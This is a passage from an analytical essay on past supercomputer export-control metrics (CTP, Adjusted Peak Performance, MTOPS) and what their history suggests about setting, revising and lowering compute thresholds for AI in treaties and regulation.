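The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which is built to apply one operation to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The four-processor computer does 2 billion 64-bit operations a second, or 0.002 teraflops. Multiplied by 0.3, that gives a rating of 0.0006 WT, regardless of how fast the computer does 32-bit arithmetic.

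Adjusted Peak Performance dropped CTP's adjustment for number length and its discounts for extra processors and slow links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says exporters could usually calculate the new rating from a manufacturer's published literature. Calculating CTP had sometimes required a manufacturer's private data, and even then experts could disagree about the result.

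Officials added the weighting for processor type, which CTP had lacked, because vector supercomputers came much closer to their peak speed on the programs that mattered for national security. The limit of 0.75 WT therefore allowed an ordinary machine with 2.5 teraflops but a vector machine with only 0.83. The Bureau calls the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors a rough approximation of how the two types compared. It also considered and rejected formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, because they raised problems of definition or needed even more private data. That objection has weakened for AI chips, whose makers publish their memory bandwidth, and the Bureau now limits memory bandwidth for some exports to China.

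APP left the gap for clusters open. In the guide's figures, a Cray supercomputer with 4,096 AMD Opteron processors rates 6.39 WT. Four-processor servers joined by Ethernet, using the same kind of processor at the same clock speed, rate 0.00624 WT however many servers there are, so the difference for 4,096 processors is about a thousandfold. Officials accepted this because China already had clusters of ordinary machines on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. They chose to control only the specialised machines they thought they could still withhold.

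The new limit also went out of date, though more slowly. The Wassenaar states raised it after their 2009 meeting (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*) and again after several later ones. By 2021 it stood at 29 WT, and large database servers for banks and hospitals were about to exceed it. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 WT, which the states expected to last "a few years". That is 93 times the 2006 figure, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

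APP also reflected a fixed idea of which computing was dangerous. The guide gives a rating of zero to any computer that can't do 64-bit arithmetic, so a chip built only for the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers used in AI would rate zero. An H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, but APP counts only the first figure. The US government had to write another measure to limit AI chips in 2022. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the AI chip thresholds would also catch ordinary processors if they became fast enough, although officials don't seem to have intended that.

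### What a single FLOP number would share

A cap on training FLOP avoids most of the problems that computer design caused for CTP and APP, because it counts operations instead of machines. It still needs a rule for the bit length of numbers, like the one in MIRI's draft. It also assumes that training operations are a good guide to what a model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article, accepts that assumption "with occasional surprising leaps". If developers start getting most of a model's ability from computation after training, the assumption will become as outdated as APP's 64-bit rule.

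A cap on FLOP/s or H100-equivalents would be closer to a cap on MTOPS, since all three units measure a machine's theoretical performance. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* warns that such figures become harder to compare as chip designs grow more varied.

Technical progress would make any of these limits outdated. The MTOPS export limits became too strict as ordinary computers caught up with them, so governments raised them, which exporters welcomed. A training cap would mostly become too loose instead, because algorithms would improve, and governments would have to lower it. The record of frequent increases is therefore poor evidence that rivals could agree on frequent cuts.

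### Changing a limit without renegotiating it

START I and New START each had a commission that could change the technical protocols without a formal amendment if the change didn't affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. Changing a ceiling took an amendment, which for the United States meant going back to the Senate. This worked because a warhead did about as much damage at the end of each treaty as at the start, so the ceilings didn't need to change. A commission with the same powers could update a compute treaty's list of chips or its inspection methods, but it couldn't change the 10²⁴ ceiling.

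Scheduled review would go further. The Wassenaar states have revised their lists every year since 1996, and the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. Officials still have to update a number everywhere it appears. The Bureau admitted in 2006 that its officials had repeatedly overlooked one figure in its licensing procedures, which stayed at 500 MTOPS while the main limit rose several times.

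Negotiators could also tie the limit to a measure that changes over time, so that it adjusts automatically. Experts suggested to GAO that the licence threshold could follow the list of the 500 fastest computers. That suits an export rule meant to cover only the most advanced machines, but a cap that rose with the fastest computers wouldn't restrain anyone. A schedule of cuts makes more sense for a compute cap. If the limit fell threefold each year from 10²⁴, it would reach about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. That limit would be about 400 times too high if methods had improved tenfold a year, and about eight times too low if they had improved only twofold a year.

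The main objection to easy revision is that it weakens a limit's claim to be fixed. Schelling thought a negotiator could hold a position by asking, "If not here, where?", but that question could not defend a number that had moved seven times in eight years. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS, for example, began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. The President's report named ten manufacturers as evidence that such machines would be widely available in early 2002, but GAO contacted the companies and found that only one was making them. Defense officials told GAO that the market, rather than military uses, had determined the level. The United States also raised its limit alone, while its Wassenaar partners stayed at 28,000. The partners agreed to the US figure that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

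A new counting rule can also change how much computing power a limit allows without a change to the headline number. An ordinary machine with many processors sharing a memory could do roughly 0.25 trillion 64-bit operations a second under the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS and 2.5 trillion under the 2006 limit, so the new formula raised the limit about tenfold for that machine. A treaty commission with power over technical definitions could change a limit in the same way, which is a reason to watch the counting rules as closely as the ceiling.

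But a limit that is hard to revise has drawbacks too. In 2002 the Commerce Department said it couldn't replace MTOPS without a change in the law, so exporters went on using a measure that government and industry experts had called invalid in 2000.

Negotiators could make a compute cap easier to lower than to raise. If the commission had to agree on each cut, the state with the better algorithms could block it. If the treaty set the cuts in advance and both sides had to agree to stop them, the state that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade its rival. Governments might refuse to sign, because they would be promising cuts years ahead without knowing how fast algorithms would improve.
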